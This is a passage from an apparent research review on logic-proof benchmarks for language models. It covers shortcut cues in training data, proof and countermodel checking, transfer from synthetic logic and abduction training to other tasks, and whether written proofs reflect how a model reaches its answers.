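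*k* = 1 / (2(1 − *P*))

*k* is 20 when *P* is 97.5% and about 56 when *P* is 99.1%. Each added feature makes the groups more lopsided, and nobody has a complete list of features to balance.

BERT relied on the number of rules. When Zhang and colleagues balanced most of the rules-first data for this feature, accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced test. Training on balanced data raised accuracy on the labels-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%. The rule count therefore explains some of the failure, but much of it remained after training on balanced data.

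This argument applies most directly to models trained on a benchmark's own generator. A general-purpose model that has never seen SimpleLogic can't have learned how often its problems with 80 rules have the answer "true". But developers also train models on synthetic logic puzzles, so a recent model may have learned similar cues from a similar generator.

### How far a required proof closes the shortcut

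A model can't tell which rules to cite from the number of rules in a puzzle. If a proof uses five different rules out of 40 in a fixed order, there are about 79 million possible sequences. A cue that raises a model's score on true-or-false questions by 40 points would therefore barely raise its proof score.

In one version of the training data in *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025), the negative examples always contained one more distinct symbol than the positive ones. A network trained only on the labels learned to count the symbols, but the bias made little difference to a network trained to write out its steps.

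Asking a model for its reasoning doesn't help if nobody checks it. *LAMBADA* (2022) reports that on ProofWriter, most chains of thought that reached the right label contained wrong proofs. In 50 such cases, the main faults were invented facts or rules, applying a rule when only some of its conditions held, and invalid steps.

One gap in proof checking is that an unprovable statement has no proof to check, so a model can still guess "unknown" or "false" from surface cues. A benchmark could instead ask for a countermodel, a situation where the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. If the puzzle says that Alice is calm and that calm people are kind, a countermodel to "Alice is rich" is that she is calm, kind and nothing else. Juran and colleagues attach countermodels to their own unprovable problems, and a program can check them without a solver.

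A model can also learn habits for choosing steps that work only on one kind of problem. The checker would rightly accept its valid proofs, but its success rate could fall sharply on a different sample. For instance, ProofWriter's all-at-once model proved far fewer depth-5 statements when trained only to depth 3. So proof benchmarks also need test problems from a second generator, much as ABD tests explanations on held-out worlds.

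### Training on proofs and testing on other tasks

If writing proofs draws on a general skill, training on proofs should improve other kinds of reasoning. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, tested this with FLD×2, a set of computer-generated proofs in English. They trained Llama-3.1-70B on 100,000 examples, each with proof steps and an answer, and tested it on existing benchmarks in several subjects. For comparison, they also trained it on two older sets of rule puzzles. The table gives average scores in percent.

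| Extra training | Logic | Mathematics | Code | Inference from everyday text | Mostly commonsense and science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 60.0 | 46.2 | 73.7 | 67.7 |
| PARARULE-Plus | 57.7 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 73.5 | 67.6 |
| RuleTaker | 61.4 | 62.1 | 50.8 | 75.4 | 68.4 |
| FLD×2 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 52.4 | 76.1 | 68.5 |

Training on FLD×2 raised the logic score by 8.7 points and mathematics by 3.3, but commonsense and science by only 0.8. It also raised accuracy on AbductionRules, a test of abduction, from 84.0% to 95.7%, although all the FLD×2 examples are deductive.

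The comparison sets make the results harder to explain. Training on PARARULE-Plus raised code scores by 3.0 points but changed almost nothing else, so perhaps half of FLD×2's gain on code has little to do with the quality of its logic. Morishita and colleagues attribute FLD×2's success to features such as its large vocabulary and varied rules. Those features don't explain why RuleTaker helped much more than PARARULE-Plus, because the two sets look the same on every feature listed.

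It also isn't clear that the model learned to build long proofs. In a test with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, FLD×2 raised the logic score from 42.8% to 52.2%. A version with only single-step proofs still raised it to 51.5%. The model may mainly have learned to stick to the given premises and to notice when they are insufficient.

The gains also depended on an optimiser that kept the weights close to their original values. Without it, the trained models did worse than the untrained one, presumably because made-up facts displaced real knowledge.

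Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, ran a narrower test with ProverQA. For each ProverQA problem, a language model invents a background story, Prover9 helps build the logic, and the language model writes the premises in English. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on ProverQA, ProofWriter or FOLIO, and scored only its answers. The table shows the change in score in percentage points, with results in bold where the model was trained and tested on the same dataset.

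| Trained on | ProverQA easy | ProverQA medium | ProverQA hard | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO | Average on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA | **+21.4** | **+44.0** | **+34.6** | +8.8 | +8.8 | +5.0 | +7.5 |
| ProofWriter | −31.0 | +8.4 | +13.6 | +12.4 | **+14.8** | −13.6 | −2.0 |
| FOLIO | −22.4 | −1.8 | −2.6 | −16.2 | −14.0 | **+6.4** | −11.4 |

Each dataset improved scores on its own test, but only ProverQA improved the average on other tests. Even ProverQA's gains were several times larger on its own test, and all the tests are logic puzzles. The 5-point gain on FOLIO is also weak evidence because, judging from the percentages, the test had 140 questions, so the gain is only seven more right answers.

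Apparent transfer to other reasoning can come from a shortcut in the training data. Juran and colleagues trained a small model on labels from problems whose steps were mostly unavoidable, and compared it with one trained on problems that allowed detours. The first model seemed to do 11 points better on an outside set of logic problems, but its training data also had a stronger link between negation and the answer "false". Once they balanced this, they found no clear difference on any test across fourteen training runs.

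Training a model to write proofs doesn't always improve its answers, even on the same kind of question. Saha and colleagues found that PRover, trained with proofs on depth-0 questions only, beat an answer-only model by 15% on a test that went up to depth 5. But *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* (2020) reports that on questions about short stories, models that skipped the proof tended to answer better. This may be because the proofs that the other models wrote were often invalid and led to wrong answers.

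### Training on abduction and puzzles

In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi and colleagues trained four small models on abduction tasks and tested them on 11 other tasks, including clinical questions, debugging and murder mysteries. Every model improved on every task, by 7.4 points on average. They also ran controls on two of the models, and these results are the most informative. The table gives the average change in points over the 11 tasks.

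| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating written solutions to the abduction tasks | −0.41 | −0.42 |
| Reinforcement learning on deductive and general reasoning | −0.80 | −1.73 |
| Reinforcement learning on abduction, rewarding correct answers | +5.91 | +3.77 |
| The same, with an LLM judge also rewarding the reasoning | +8.15 | +7.31 |

Training on the same tasks helped when the models learned by trial and error, but not when they imitated solutions. Reinforcement learning on deduction and general reasoning didn't help either, which suggests that not all practice with checkable reasoning transfers.

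Much of the average gain comes from the murder mysteries. Scores on them rose by 24 to 31 points, and without them the average gain is a little over 5 points. The mysteries normally offer two suspects, so the untrained models' scores of 20% to 26% are well below chance. Something other than weak reasoning probably held those models back. But practice with the answer format can't fully explain the gain, because the general-reasoning control had the same practice and didn't improve on the mysteries.

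Puzzles with automatic checks can also help with mathematics. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of grid puzzle, with no mathematics in this stage of training. They then gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 hard olympiad problems. The share it solved at least once rose in steps:

- 16% before the puzzle training
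- 23% after imitating a stronger model's puzzle solutions
- 29% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct grids
- 36% when the reward also favoured unusual but correct solutions

The last two figures are for alternative versions of the reinforcement learning. With the ordinary reward, about half of the total gain came from imitating the stronger model, which may have passed on habits it learned from mathematics. The gain from each step is also only six or seven problems out of 100. The checker tested only the finished grid, so this is evidence about practice with checkable answers, not about writing proofs.

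The gains seem to fade as tasks become less like those used in training. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose 2.9 points on average in the domains the models had trained on and fell 3.2 points in others. In controlled runs with one small model, training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine.

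### Do better provers do better elsewhere?

A test can predict a skill without being a good way to teach it. A vocabulary test may predict how well someone reads, even though memorising its words wouldn't make anyone a much better reader. Similarly, proof scores could predict other abilities even if training on proofs does little to improve them. To find out, researchers would have to compare many models' proof scores with their scores on other tasks.

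Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that models with similar scores on final-answer tests can score very differently on writing proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, slightly above o3, but on ProofGrid's combinatorial proof-writing task o4-mini scored 6% and o3 scored 22%. DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were half a point apart on MATH 500 but 45 points apart on ProofGrid's easy writing task.

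An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model can get full marks without a valid argument. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that o4-mini's proof scores fit better with users' experience that impressive benchmark results often fail to carry over to demanding work, but they don't measure performance on that work. The contrast between o4-mini's AIME and ProofGrid scores shows that the two tests measure different things, but not which one better predicts performance on other tasks. It could equally show that a model can be poor at ProofGrid and excellent at contest mathematics.

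The test conditions may have differed too. Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote the 99.5% without saying whether o4-mini could run code, and running code would make many contest problems easier.

A rough calculation from Qi and colleagues' results gives a correlation of about 0.87 between answer scores on ProofWriter and FOLIO, across the seven models they tested with a chain of thought. That is high, but both benchmarks test logic, and the models range from 7 billion parameters to the strongest of 2024. Larger models tend to do better at most things, so almost any two benchmarks would correlate in such a group. A more useful study would compare models of similar general ability and test whether the better provers also do better outside logic.

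*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison, although it uses checkable answers instead of proofs. It applies different kinds of reinforcement learning to the same base model. The resulting models scored similarly on mathematics and code, with 77.6% to 81.0% on MATH500, but ranged from 29.9 to 61.2 on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended requests. Models with similar scores on checkable questions can therefore differ widely on open-ended ones. However, open-ended tests reward style as well as reasoning, and the mathematics scores are too close together to yield a meaningful correlation.

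### What the premises leave out

Most proof benchmarks give the model all the premises it needs, in wording meant to have one reading, and ask a question with a definite answer. Even "unknown" is a definite answer. They therefore leave out much of what people do when they reason:

- choosing which facts matter, or which missing fact to look up
- deciding what an ambiguous sentence means
- weighing evidence that is uncertain or conflicting
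- noticing that a question is confused or assumes something false
- deciding which conclusions are worth trying to prove

Unclear wording in a puzzle can noticeably affect scores. FLD×2 often states a general rule with "something" where most writers would use "everything", and models tend to read the rule as being about one particular thing. Juran and colleagues changed only this word in 161 problems. Accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss-120b and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though both gains are close to the margin of error.

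Training on complete information can also teach models to assume that anything unstated is false. Some of Juran and colleagues' training problems list every fact about a small world, so anything unlisted really is false. Models trained on them began to call statements about ordinary FOLIO passages false when the text left them open. Hiding some of the facts during training fixed this. But with every training mixture the researchers tried, models still tended to answer that a conclusion followed even after a premise it needed was removed.

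Some questions require comparing reasons instead of following them to a conclusion. Morishita and colleagues describe one that their model still got wrong after training. The question was which feature matters least for a beaver building a home in water: waterproof fur, webbed hind feet, large sharp teeth or a flat wide tail. There is a reasonable argument that each feature is useful, so the model has to judge which argument is weakest for this question. The expected answer is the teeth, because they have the least to do with water.

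### Does the written proof show how the model got there?

A checker reads only the finished proof, which need not describe the computation that produced it. A model might settle on an answer first and then write a proof to support it, recall a similar proof from its training data, or need each written line to work out the next. If these processes produce the same proof, the checker gives the same result.

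Zhang and colleagues' hand-built version of BERT shows that a network can deduce without writing out its steps. Its first layer reads the puzzle, and each later layer applies the rules once, so it completes up to ten steps before it outputs a single label. If a network like this wrote a proof afterwards, the proof could be valid even though the answer didn't depend on it.

The same caution applies to studies of written reasoning. Maniparambil and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made their model write 70% fewer passages in which it tried out a hypothesis and 80% fewer in which it backtracked. The model may also have considered fewer alternatives, but it could have rejected some without writing them down.

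One way to test whether a model uses its written steps is to change or delete one and see whether the answer changes. ProofWriter's iterative method makes the answer depend on the steps by design. ProofWriter's self-confirmation test and ProofGrid's Epistemic Stability Index don't test for this dependence, because they only compare a model's proofs with its separate judgements of the steps.

A reasonable reply is that valid proofs are worth measuring however they were produced. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid if Claude had found it by luck. Mathematicians' published proofs rarely record false starts, and nobody rejects them for that. If a checker verifies every output and people have confirmed that the formal statement says what was intended, users can rely on the result without knowing how the model works.

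How a model reaches its answer matters more when no checker can verify the answer. Someone who asks a model whether a contract is enforceable can't check the answer the way Lean checks a proof. A high proof score would be relevant if the model used the same methods for both tasks, but the proofs can't show that it does. Testing the model on contracts whose enforceability lawyers already know would provide more direct evidence.
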